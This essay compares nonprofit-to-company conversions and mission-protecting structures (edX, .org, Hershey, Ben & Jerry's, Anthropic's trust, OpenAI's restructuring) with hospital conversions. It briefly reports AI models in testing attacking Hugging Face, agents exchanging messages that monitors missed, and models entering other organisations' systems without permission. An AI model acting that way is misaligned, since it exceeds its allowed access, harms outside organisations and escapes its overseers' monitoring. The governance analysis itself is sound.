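### edX and its new owner's debts

xAI had never been a charity. edX, which offers online courses from universities, was a nonprofit that Harvard and MIT founded in 2012. In 2021 they sold it for $800 million in cash to 2U, a company that ran online degrees for universities. 2U promised to operate edX as a public benefit company, keep a free way to follow courses, and protect learners' data.

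2U owned all of edX, so under a rule like Delaware's, which lets only shareholders sue over a company's public benefit, only 2U could have sued over edX's. It would have been suing its own subsidiary over decisions it controlled.

Debt turned out to be the greater danger. 2U borrowed heavily to buy edX, and in July 2024 it filed for bankruptcy. Its lenders took over the company and cut its debt by more than half, and its shareholders lost their investment. edX kept running throughout. Benefit-company status does not limit how much a parent may borrow, and the promises to learners did not limit it either. The protections for Steward's hospitals in Massachusetts had the same gap.

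It is harder to say whether learners lost anything. edX started charging for graded assignments a few years before the sale to 2U, while it was still a nonprofit, so 2U did not introduce every restriction on free courses.

The charity did well from the sale. The $800 million went to a nonprofit that Harvard and MIT set up to improve online education, now called Axim Collaborative. Because it took cash, 2U's bankruptcy did not affect the money. HealthNet's foundation did well by taking shares, but this nonprofit would have lost nearly everything if it had taken shares in 2U. It also kept Open edX, the free software behind the courses, so universities can still use it whatever happens to 2U. edX is one of the better examples for the sale view, although the mission survives mainly in what the charity kept and what it can now fund.

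### Why ICANN refused to let .org be sold

In November 2019 the Internet Society, a nonprofit, agreed to sell the Public Interest Registry to Ethos Capital, a private-equity firm, for $1.135 billion. The registry, also a nonprofit, runs the .org domain, which charities worldwide use for their websites. A charity that has used the same address for twenty years cannot easily change it, so the registry's owner has the kind of market power that let large Blue Cross insurers raise premiums. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, had removed the limit on .org prices a few months earlier.

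Ethos answered its critics with promises, which it offered to write into the registry's contract with ICANN:

- Price rises would average no more than 10 per cent a year for eight years, which would still allow prices to more than double.
- A new stewardship council could veto changes to the registry's policies on censorship and personal data.
- A fund would support projects for .org users.

Ethos also discussed making the registry a benefit company.

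ICANN's contract gave it the right to approve or refuse a change of control, and its board refused on 30 April 2020. The board objected to replacing a nonprofit with a company that would have to serve its investors. The deal would also have left the registry with $360 million of debt, to be repaid from .org users' payments. The board doubted that the council would be properly independent, and saw no clear reason why the registry had to change its form to develop new business.

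Two weeks earlier, California's then attorney general, Xavier Becerra, had urged ICANN to reject the sale. He had no direct authority over Ethos, but ICANN is a California nonprofit, so he supervised its directors. In his letter, he criticised the secrecy around Ethos's plans and the debt, and warned that his office would take whatever action was necessary. It is unclear how much the letter influenced the board, which had heard similar objections from nonprofits for months, but it gave the directors a reason to worry about their own legal duties if they approved the sale.

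Ethos's promises were far more specific than anything Delaware requires of a PBC. ICANN rejected them, and the registry is still a nonprofit. One reason for the rejection was that ICANN would have had to enforce the promises itself, in a kind of dispute between the registry and its users that it had never handled.

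## Foundations and trusts that appoint a company's board

The directors of a public benefit corporation have wide discretion in how they weigh its mission, so it matters who chooses them. A charity chooses OpenAI's directors, and a trust whose members own no shares chooses some of Anthropic's. Both arrangements have precedents. Foundations have controlled large companies in Denmark for generations, and two American food companies, Hershey and Ben & Jerry's, have had owners or directors who were supposed to care about something besides profit.

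### Danish companies owned by foundations

An industrial foundation owns a business but has no owners of its own who could take the profits. *Enterprise Foundations* (Thomsen and Kavadis) gives Bosch, Rolex, Ikea and Tata as examples of businesses owned this way. Industrial foundations matter most in Denmark, where *Industrial Foundations in the Danish Economy* (Thomsen, 2013) found that foundation-owned companies accounted for only 5 to 10 per cent of the economy but most of the stock market's value and most spending on research and development.

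On profitability, growth and stock returns, foundation-owned companies have done about as well as others, or slightly better. Thomsen and colleagues, in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (2018), also found that they replace managers less often, borrow less, plan further ahead and survive longer. Standard economic theory predicts instead that such companies will be badly run, because the foundation's board members gain nothing personally when profits rise and so have little reason to watch the managers closely. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* adds that these boards can become secretive if no court or regulator supervises them.

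Some of this is probably because founders are more likely to hand a foundation a thriving company than a failing one. The low debt is still interesting, because debt drove edX's owner, 2U, into bankruptcy, and no promise about edX's mission could prevent that.

A company can survive without its mission, though, and its survival is often one of a Danish foundation's aims. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls Novo Nordisk, the maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, aims to give the business a stable base and to fund science and humanitarian work. In October 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that its chair and six other directors would leave after a disagreement with the foundation about how much of the board to replace. The company was losing ground to its competitor Eli Lilly at the time, so the foundation was using its power over the board much as an impatient shareholder would.

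For Novo Nordisk this causes little conflict, because selling more medicine usually helps patients and pays for the foundation's grants. But an AI developer's mission may require it to sell less or delay sales. The Danish research is good evidence that a company can prosper under an owner with no profit motive of its own, but it offers little evidence on whether such an owner would give up a large profit to prevent harm to outsiders.

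OpenAI's structure is closer to the Danish one than Anthropic's is, because the OpenAI Foundation is also a large shareholder. But Danish companies have tended to perform better when the foundation's board is more separate from the company's, and at OpenAI the two boards have largely the same members.

### Why Hershey's trust could not sell

Milton Hershey left control of his chocolate company to a trust that pays for a school for needy children. In 2002 the trust held 77 per cent of the votes and 31 per cent of the common shares, according to Convenience Store News' *Hershey Trust Halts Sale*. That July its trustees decided to sell because they thought too much of the school's money was in one company. Wrigley, the chewing-gum maker, offered $12.5 billion for Hershey.

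Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale. He argued that it could devastate the town of Hershey, where about 6,200 people worked for the company. Judge Warren Morgan temporarily blocked the sale, and the trustees then abandoned it.

Sitkoff and Klick (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimated what this cost from the share price, which jumped from $62.50 to $78.30 when investors heard about the sale and fell to $65 after the trustees abandoned it. After adjusting for how the shares would otherwise have moved, they put the loss at roughly $850 million for the trust and $2.7 billion for all shareholders. On those figures, Fisher protected the town at the expense of the children the trust was meant to serve. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* calls his conduct outrageous and points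 out that Hershey himself had considered selling the company more than once.

The children may not have lost much by missing out on another $850 million, because the trust was already worth $5.5 billion, or more than $4 million for each of the school's nearly 1,300 pupils. Morgan called the trustees "distant and disconnected from the charitable interests they serve", according to Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board*, and ordered them to notify the attorney general before any future attempt to sell.

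The Hershey trust kept control of the company only because an outside official forced it to. Reuters (2016) reported that the trust still owned close to a third of Hershey and that this stake made up more than two-thirds of its investments. The OpenAI Foundation has the same good reason to diversify, and it could one day decide to give up control of OpenAI for the sake of its grants. Anthropic's trust has no money in Anthropic, so it has no such reason to give up control.

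### How Ben & Jerry's lost its independent directors

When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to share control with independent directors who would protect the brand's "social mission". Fried (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits* that Unilever could not remove these directors and that they appointed their own successors. On paper, they were better protected than almost any other company directors.

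The arrangement lasted about 25 years. In 2024 Ben & Jerry's and its independent board sued Unilever, accusing it of silencing the brand's political views. Unilever replied that its contracts allowed its actions. In December 2025 Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, and kept a 19.9 per cent stake.

By late January 2026 six of the eight directors had gone, and the two who remained had links to Magnum or Unilever. According to Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026), a new nine-year limit on directors' terms, applied retroactively, ended the terms of three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. Ben & Jerry's also alleges, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026), that Magnum changed the bylaws so that the board could meet without any independent directors. If so,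 Magnum got round the ban on removing directors by changing how long they could serve and who had to attend board meetings.

The courts have not helped the directors much so far. On 21 August 2026 a federal judge in New York, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He ruled that the independent directors and the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity the brand funds, had no right to sue on the company's behalf, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). Claims about payments and the running of the board continue, mainly against Magnum, so a court could still find that Magnum broke the agreement.

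Fried, by contrast, calls Ben & Jerry's a spectacular failure caused by directors who answer to nobody. He says it is the only company besides OpenAI and Anthropic to have used such "mission" directors, and thinks those two are exposing investors to the same risk. The Danish companies are a better precedent than he allows, because their foundations don't answer to outside investors either, yet those investors have done reasonably well. However, Danish foundations have their own money in the business, unlike the directors at Ben & Jerry's or Anthropic's trustees.

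### The shares that control Anthropic

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The lawyers who designed it explained in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a group of experts in AI and ethics would gradually gain the power to elect most of the board. Anthropic described a revised structure to investors in its October 2026 registration statement, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, sets out five kinds of share:

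| Share | Who holds it | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | The public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| Class N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| Class F (a single share) | A company formed by the seven founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters | No |
| Class T (a single share) | The trust | Generally elects and removes most directors | No |
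| Class E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

As Ortutay explains, the trust fills only three of the board's seven seats on its own, though many accounts credit it with four. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders have a majority of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but it can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

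Suppose the trustees think a new model is too dangerous to release and the founders disagree. The trustees can replace their three directors with people who will vote against the release, and the founders can count on their own three. The seventh director, whom neither side can replace alone, then casts the deciding vote. The trust can therefore prevent the founders from choosing a majority of the board, but it cannot be sure of having one itself.

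According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the trustees also have no authority over strategy or daily management. It is less clear who has the final word on a release. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, thinks the registration statement shows who can pause one, but Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, found no clear answer in it. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, found no clear answer either, and had seen no explicit requirement for managers to leave such decisions to the board.

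### Who chooses the trustees and who can overrule them

The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms, elect their own successors, and may not own Anthropic shares. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and Frazier thinks their involvement could either preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

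Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined Anthropic's trust in July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs followed in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. That seems fair on the whole. Bernanke knows a great deal about how institutions fail, but he would have to rely on others to tell him whether a model was dangerous.

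There are several ways to change or bypass the trust. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could amend the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not publish the threshold. Critics worried that two or three large investors could reach it together. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and the employees can now overrule the trust if they act together. Employees may guard the mission better than Amazon or Google would, since many joined Anthropic because they worry about AI. But many also own shares, and in November 2023 OpenAI's employees made its board take Sam Altman back.

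Outsiders could not check the details of the trust before the listing. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an early October post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) pointed out that neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public, and that the voting agreement might oblige the trust to vote in particular ways. No attorney general supervises the trust as a charity. According to the 2023 announcement, the right to enforce the trust's terms belongs to Anthropic and to shareholders with a large enough stake, the same parties the trust is supposed to restrain.

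The founders' power has limits too. If most of the remaining founders cannot agree on how to vote their share, their votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, according to Popular AI. Once enough founders have left, Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company. For now, the mission depends mostly on seven people who say they believe in it. They have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which weakens one motive for putting profit first, but they may still want Anthropic to beat its competitors.

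### What the stock-market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion from the public and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

The new structure gives Anthropic more protection from its new shareholders than most listed companies have. The founders keep 50.1 per cent of the general vote no matter how many Class A shares the company issues. By contrast, the OpenAI Foundation's percentage stake falls whenever OpenAI sells new shares, although the foundation keeps the right to appoint directors.

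Anthropic's trust, however, seems to have lost some control over the board. Before the listing it elected four of the seven directors outright, as loops describes. Now it elects three and needs the founders' agreement on the fourth. The Nasdaq stock exchange normally requires independent directors to choose a company's nominees, but it exempts "controlled companies", in which one person or group holds most of the votes. Anthropic considers itself one, and the exemption allows the founders to control the committee that must approve the fourth director.

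The listing brings more disclosure. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that this could be as powerful as any of the special shares, because many more people will be asking questions and Anthropic will want to keep investors' trust. He is probably right about finances, since the law specifies what a listed company must report about them, but it is much less specific about safety tests.

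Anthropic's registration statement has a section on the risks of its governance structure. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned the risk of human extinction only briefly and played down its willingness to accept real costs for safety. It also told investors that its business would lose to rivals unless it used AI to improve AI. An amendment on 2 November added text on AI safety, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Lawyers write such documents to prevent shareholder lawsuits, so their tone is weak evidence of what the founders think. Still, a director who later wanted to slow down the use of AI to improve AI would be going against what the company had told investors.

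### Whether the trust has used its powers

The trust's only known actions are appointments. In April 2026 it put Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, on Anthropic's board, which gave its appointees four of the seven seats. In May another of its appointees, Jay Kreps, resigned. The trust had not replaced him by 7 October, which left three directors on each side and meant the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. In the first nine months of 2026, the trust's appointees had a majority for at most seven weeks. The trustees could have filled the seat at any time, and leaving it empty for more than four months while Anthropic was preparing its listing is a bad sign.

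The decision that most needed a check came earlier, in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. In 2023 it had promised to pause training, or hold back a model, if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. Anthropic's policy required the board to consult the trust before changing these commitments, but nobody has published what the trustees advised. They may have agreed with the change. If they didn't, their appointees could not have outvoted the other directors, because the trustees had not yet filled their fourth board seat.

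NPR reports that critics expect the listing to test Anthropic's commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement to mean that Anthropic thinks slowing down works only if the whole industry does it. Anthropic is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its competitors do, but it is not willing to slow down alone. At the listing, Amodei said Anthropic had been obsessed with safety from the start and that such an obsession would make a gigantic difference to how AI turns out.

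The argument about competitors is serious, because if Anthropic stopped, others would carry on and it would lose whatever influence it has over how they behave. But that was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. A promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic could withdraw this one without the consent of anyone outside the company. The trust did not stop Anthropic from removing its most important limit on itself. This does not prove that Anthropic acted for money, since a director who cared only about the mission could have voted the same way.

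### The AI Now comparison

Lévesque thinks the problem is general. The AI Now Institute, a research institute critical of large AI companies, published her study on the day of the listing. She compares the legal structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, with what the companies have done, and considers how someone might enforce their missions. Alphabet is an ordinary company, so if structure made a difference, Anthropic and OpenAI should behave better than Alphabet when profit and mission conflict. She concludes that all three resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest".

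Alphabet and Anthropic are too similar in structure for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of Anthropic's trust. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* describes how Alphabet has some shares with ten votes each and others with none, an arrangement companies typically use to keep founders and executives in charge. Anthropic's founders now have a majority of the general votes too. If the two companies behave alike, that could be because founders have voting control of both, and the trust might matter more once Anthropic's founders have gone.

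"Any tensions" is also a very strong claim, which a single clear exception would refute. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by labelling the company a risk to its supply chain, which threatened its business with the government and its contractors. The refusal could still have helped Anthropic's reputation and eventually its profits, but the same might be true of almost any responsible act. If that makes the act self-interested, no evidence could count against Lévesque's conclusion.

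A fair count must also include decisions that nobody outside the companies sees. Critics don't hear about it when a company quietly delays a model because of a failed test, but they notice when it drops a public promise, so the companies look worse than they are. There may also be an opposite bias, because companies like to publicise their sacrifices and keep quiet about the risks they accept.

Lévesque's evidence better supports a narrower claim, also made in AI Now's announcement of the study, that corporate structure alone does not force AI companies to live up to their missions. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023 but could not prevent his return, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause despite having a trust. *Artificial Intelligence*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, attributes Altman's return to Microsoft, an investor and supplier, and to employees whom OpenAI could not replace.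 Neither needed a vote on the board, so taking votes away from business partners, as Anthropic has done, removes only part of their influence.

Her explanation, that these companies need too much capital to resist investors, is plausible but incomplete. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing, according to Mowshowitz, and its new shareholders cannot outvote its founders. The stronger pressure may come from Anthropic's commitments to spend on computing, which Rijo puts at $895.4 billion. Its cash, including what it raised in November, covers roughly a quarter of that. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or new investors, so a long pause, even one that every director wanted, could leave Anthropic unable to pay its suppliers.

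## How far the health-care record applies to AI developers

Critics of OpenAI's restructuring cited health care mainly as a precedent about money. Public Citizen (2024) told California's attorney general that Blue Cross of California was perhaps the key precedent, because of the money the state had recovered for charity. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) likewise asked for OpenAI's charitable assets to go to independent nonprofits. That use of the analogy is fairly secure, since a charity's assets remain charitable whether it runs an insurer or an AI laboratory. Predicting how an AI developer will behave from how hospitals behaved is a bigger step. The prediction rests on these premises:

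1. After converting, some hospitals and insurers treated people worse, especially where outsiders could not see it or customers had nowhere else to go.
2. Owners' interest in profit caused much of this, and not just the upheaval of a takeover or money troubles that had started earlier.
3. AI developers resemble hospitals in the ways that let owners profit from neglecting a mission.
4. AI developers do not differ from hospitals in some other way that would prevent the harm.

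The argument is uncertain even before it is applied to AI, because researchers disagree about how often conversions harmed patients and why. If each of its four premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 41 per cent. The conclusion could still be right for other reasons, such as Hart and colleagues' theory of what owners do when contracts have gaps.

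OpenAI's lawyers rejected the comparison with health-care conversions because its nonprofit was keeping control, but Blue Cross of California had said much the same about WellPoint. In Fortune (2026), the coalition Eyes on OpenAI said OpenAI would be the first tax-exempt 501(c)(3) charity to take a company it controls public. That may be literally true, since Blue Cross insurers had lost their federal tax exemption by the time WellPoint went public, but WellPoint is still a close precedent. OpenAI preferred to compare itself with Mozilla, but Mozilla's charitable foundation owns all of the company behind the Firefox browser, so that company has no outside shareholders expecting a return.

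### Where developers resemble hospitals

The difficulty of judging quality is probably a worse problem in AI than in hospitals. Patients cannot easily judge a hospital's care, but a manager who replaces experienced nurses at least knows about the change. With AI, outsiders cannot easily judge a model's safety, and sometimes the developer can't either. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early 2026, it applied the safeguards it reserves for models with "High" hacking ability. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but it could not rule it out. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI also took a week to realise that its own models were behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

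Insiders had a large role in both the health-care conversions and OpenAI's restructuring. Sloan cites a review which found that nonprofit trustees started most hospital conversions to for-profit status. OpenAI's board also planned the restructuring, and most of its members then sat on the new company's board. Their potential gains are less clear than those at HealthNet, where executives bought shares cheaply, but some of OpenAI's directors have stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI.

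Hospital conversions and OpenAI's restructuring both depend on oversight by an attorney general, but attorneys general have stronger powers over hospitals. A nonprofit hospital in California needs the attorney general's written consent before a sale, and regulations require essential services to continue for at least five years. Rhode Island has a separate law for hospital conversions, and its attorney general got the legislature to lengthen the monitoring period and raise the fines. OpenAI's agreement with California rests on general charity law, which was not written for such deals.

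### Failing hospitals and a booming company

Hospitals and OpenAI both needed capital, but many of the hospitals needed it to survive. The number of community hospitals in the United States fell from 5,830 in 1980 to 4,956 in 1999, and Sloan described the industry as "more like steel than e-commerce". A state that asked too much of a buyer could lose the hospital. California Healthline reports that Prime Healthcare withdrew from buying the six Daughters of Charity hospitals because it found the attorney general's conditions "onerous". BlueMountain later accepted similar conditions.

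OpenAI was in no such danger, so Jennings and Bonta could afford to ask for more than most hospital regulators could.

An organization may also find it easier to keep its mission when it is financially secure. Sloan describes case studies of three teaching hospitals whose teaching did not suffer after for-profit chains bought them. All three were doing well financially, and their missions could have changed if money had run short. OpenAI has less reason to spend less on safety staff than a struggling hospital has to spend less on nurses.

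The hospital studies are a weak guide to the pressure that OpenAI's directors are most likely to feel, which is to release products early. A fast-growing company usually gains more from doing that than from cutting its payroll. The studies measured staffing, deaths and free care, but none of them measured haste.

### A mission nobody can count

A hospital can count the patients it treats and how many of them are uninsured. OpenAI's nonprofit is supposed to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but as Public Citizen pointed out, experts do not agree on what AGI is. Directors could use OpenAI's mission, like Anthropic's stated purpose, to defend opposite decisions about the same model.

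The nonprofit's original certificate of incorporation said OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which means publishing it for anyone to use. That commitment was easier to check than a vague mission, but OpenAI later dropped it. The San Francisco Foundation's petition calls the change an illegal diversion of charitable assets, though it acknowledges reasons to worry about open-source AI. A rule that forced OpenAI to publish a model capable of breaking into company networks would be easy to enforce but probably dangerous. A vague mission makes neglect hard to prove, but it also lets directors respond to dangers the founders did not foresee.

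### Newer and weaker rules

Hospitals answer to licensing bodies and to Medicare, and whatever harm followed conversions happened despite this oversight. AI developers have had much less oversight. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Under SB 53, a developer writes the framework that the state then holds it to, whereas a hospital does not set the terms of its own licence.

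In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the California law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required (Fortune, 2026). The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called its wording "ambiguous".

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. In May OpenAI published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 and European rules, which Not For Private Gain calls a watered-down version of OpenAI's older one. For example, the new framework mostly covers models that OpenAI releases to outsiders, while the older one also covers models used inside the company. The July attack came from models in internal testing.

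Outside rules on AI developers are weak, so the OpenAI Foundation's control matters more than a hospital charity's would. For the same reason, better rules could achieve more in AI than in health care, which already has many.

### Harm that spreads or cannot be undone

When a hospital cuts too many nurses, most of the harm falls on people nearby, and the owner can hire nurses again. In July, OpenAI's agents took more than 17,000 actions during a weekend-long attack on another company, and a more capable model might do damage that nobody could reverse. But ordinary faults are often easier to fix in a model than in a hospital, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it for every user at once.

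Studies of hospitals would also tend to miss a rare disaster. Suppose conversion doubled a hospital's yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. Picone and colleagues studied 133 converted hospitals. Researchers who followed that many for three years would expect 0.8 catastrophes instead of 0.4, and would still have a 45 per cent chance of seeing none. Reassuring hospital averages therefore offer little comfort to anyone whose main worry about AI is a catastrophe.

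### What OpenAI would have done otherwise

Sloan thought it essential to ask what would have happened to a hospital if it had not converted. Researchers estimated this from hundreds of similar hospitals that did not convert. OpenAI is a single case, and its main competitors, such as Anthropic, Google and Meta, do not offer the same comparison because they were never nonprofits.

Comparing OpenAI with those competitors does little to show whether its restructuring contributed to the July attack. According to Not For Private Gain, Anthropic's and Meta's models also got into other organisations' systems without permission, after someone accidentally left them in environments that were not sealed off. Neither company had converted, so the cause may be a weakness common to the industry. But the coalition considers OpenAI's incident the most serious. The restructuring, more capable models or riskier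 tests might explain the difference, and one case is not enough to separate these explanations.

Competitors also react to one another. Suppose OpenAI cut its testing of each new model from six weeks to four after restructuring, and a competitor cut its own from five weeks to three. Difference-in-differences would estimate the effect of the restructuring as zero. That estimate would be correct if outside pressure had led both companies to cut testing. But if the competitor cut testing only because OpenAI did, the restructuring caused both cuts and the method would miss all of the harm.

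Sloan describes Mark Duggan's research on a California programme that paid hospitals extra for treating many low-income patients. Nonprofit hospitals responded more strongly to the extra payments where they faced more for-profit competition.

It is also unclear what would have happened if OpenAI had not restructured. OpenAI told California that under its old structure it risked losing to richer companies with no charitable mission. That is plausible, but OpenAI might instead have grown more slowly, or offered uncapped shares only to new investors. The estimated effect of the restructuring depends on which of these alternatives it is compared with.

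Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, and that its requests for information had held up others. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging but noted that the public does not know when or why it happened. If the delays came before October 2025, they show what the committee did under the old structure, not the new one. A dated list of the committee's decisions would let readers compare the two periods. That would be more useful than any comparison with Anthropic or Google, though OpenAI's models have also changed over that time.

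### Rewriting a hospital's ten-year promise

Promises to keep services open are standard in hospital sales. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Surviving the AG Conversion Process* (2014) tells hospitals that most buyers can expect such conditions to last five to ten years. The California Attorney General's *Proposed Sale of Parkview Community Hospital Medical Center* (2019) gives a detailed example from the sale of a 193-bed nonprofit hospital in Riverside to AHMC Healthcare.

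Parkview must provide 24-hour emergency care for ten years, with 14 treatment stations at first and 28 after an expansion. It must keep at least 13 intensive-care beds for five years. The buyer must also provide at least $948,586 of charity care a year for six years, rising with inflation. If it provides less, it must pay the difference to other organisations that treat local people, so it saves nothing by falling short. The conditions also bind later owners, including anyone who buys the land.

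According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Specific Performance, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, AHMC broke similar promises at Seton, one of the former Daughters of Charity hospitals. AHMC closed the emergency department at Seton's coastal branch on 1 April 2024, more than 20 months before the promise expired. It blamed storm damage, but a state agency had found the building fit for immediate occupancy. California could rely on that finding and on the hospital's licence, and did not have to prove that anyone had received poor care. Even so, the department was still closed when the state sued.

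Safety testing is probably a model developer's nearest equivalent to an emergency department. A clause copied directly from health care would require OpenAI to test its models for dangerous abilities for ten years "at current levels". An emergency department will do roughly the same job in ten years, but a test written for today's models may be useless within two. If the clause specifies today's tests, OpenAI can comply by running tests that no longer find anything. Requiring "adequate" tests instead could easily lead to a dispute like the one between North Carolina and HCA.

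| Parkview's condition | Counterpart for a developer | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 24-hour emergency care | Tests for dangerous abilities before every release | That the tests took place, but not that they would have found a danger |
| 28 treatment stations | A fixed share of computing power for safety research | The share, with access to internal records, but not whether the research was useful |
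| $948,586 of charity care a year, or payment of the shortfall | A fixed share of revenue for outside evaluators, or payment of the shortfall to other safety researchers | The amount paid |
| Certification as a stroke centre | Certification by an outside laboratory | Whether the developer has the certificate, once experts agree on a standard |

The California Department of Justice's memorandum of OpenAI's promises contains many countable duties, such as 21 days' notice and quarterly meetings, but none sets an amount of testing. Some countable duties on testing would work. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not run its systems for monitoring models' written reasoning on the tests that led to the July attack. If it had promised to monitor every test in which a model could run code, an inspector could have shown the breach from its records. Keeping the promise might not have been enough, though,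 because an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages as early as May and did not understand the significance.

A promise to hold back dangerous models should cover every model that the developer cannot show to be below the dangerous level. If it covered only models that had definitely reached that level, OpenAI could have exempted GPT-5.3-Codex for lack of evidence. OpenAI voluntarily applied its safeguards to that model because it could not rule the danger out, but nothing in the memorandum obliges it to do so again.

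Someone also has to keep the tests up to date. Public Citizen proposed that OpenAI fund an independent expert board, which would define AGI, measure new systems against the definition and report to the attorney general. It also saw a strong argument for transferring any AGI to the State of California, which is hard to imagine. The board is more realistic, because experts can revise a test every year, whereas people drafting a contract cannot foresee ten years of AI. OpenAI would then promise to submit each model to the board's current tests and to wait for the results before releasing it. An outsider could easily check whether OpenAI kept this promise, but the value of the tests would depend on who sat on the board and how much OpenAI let them see.
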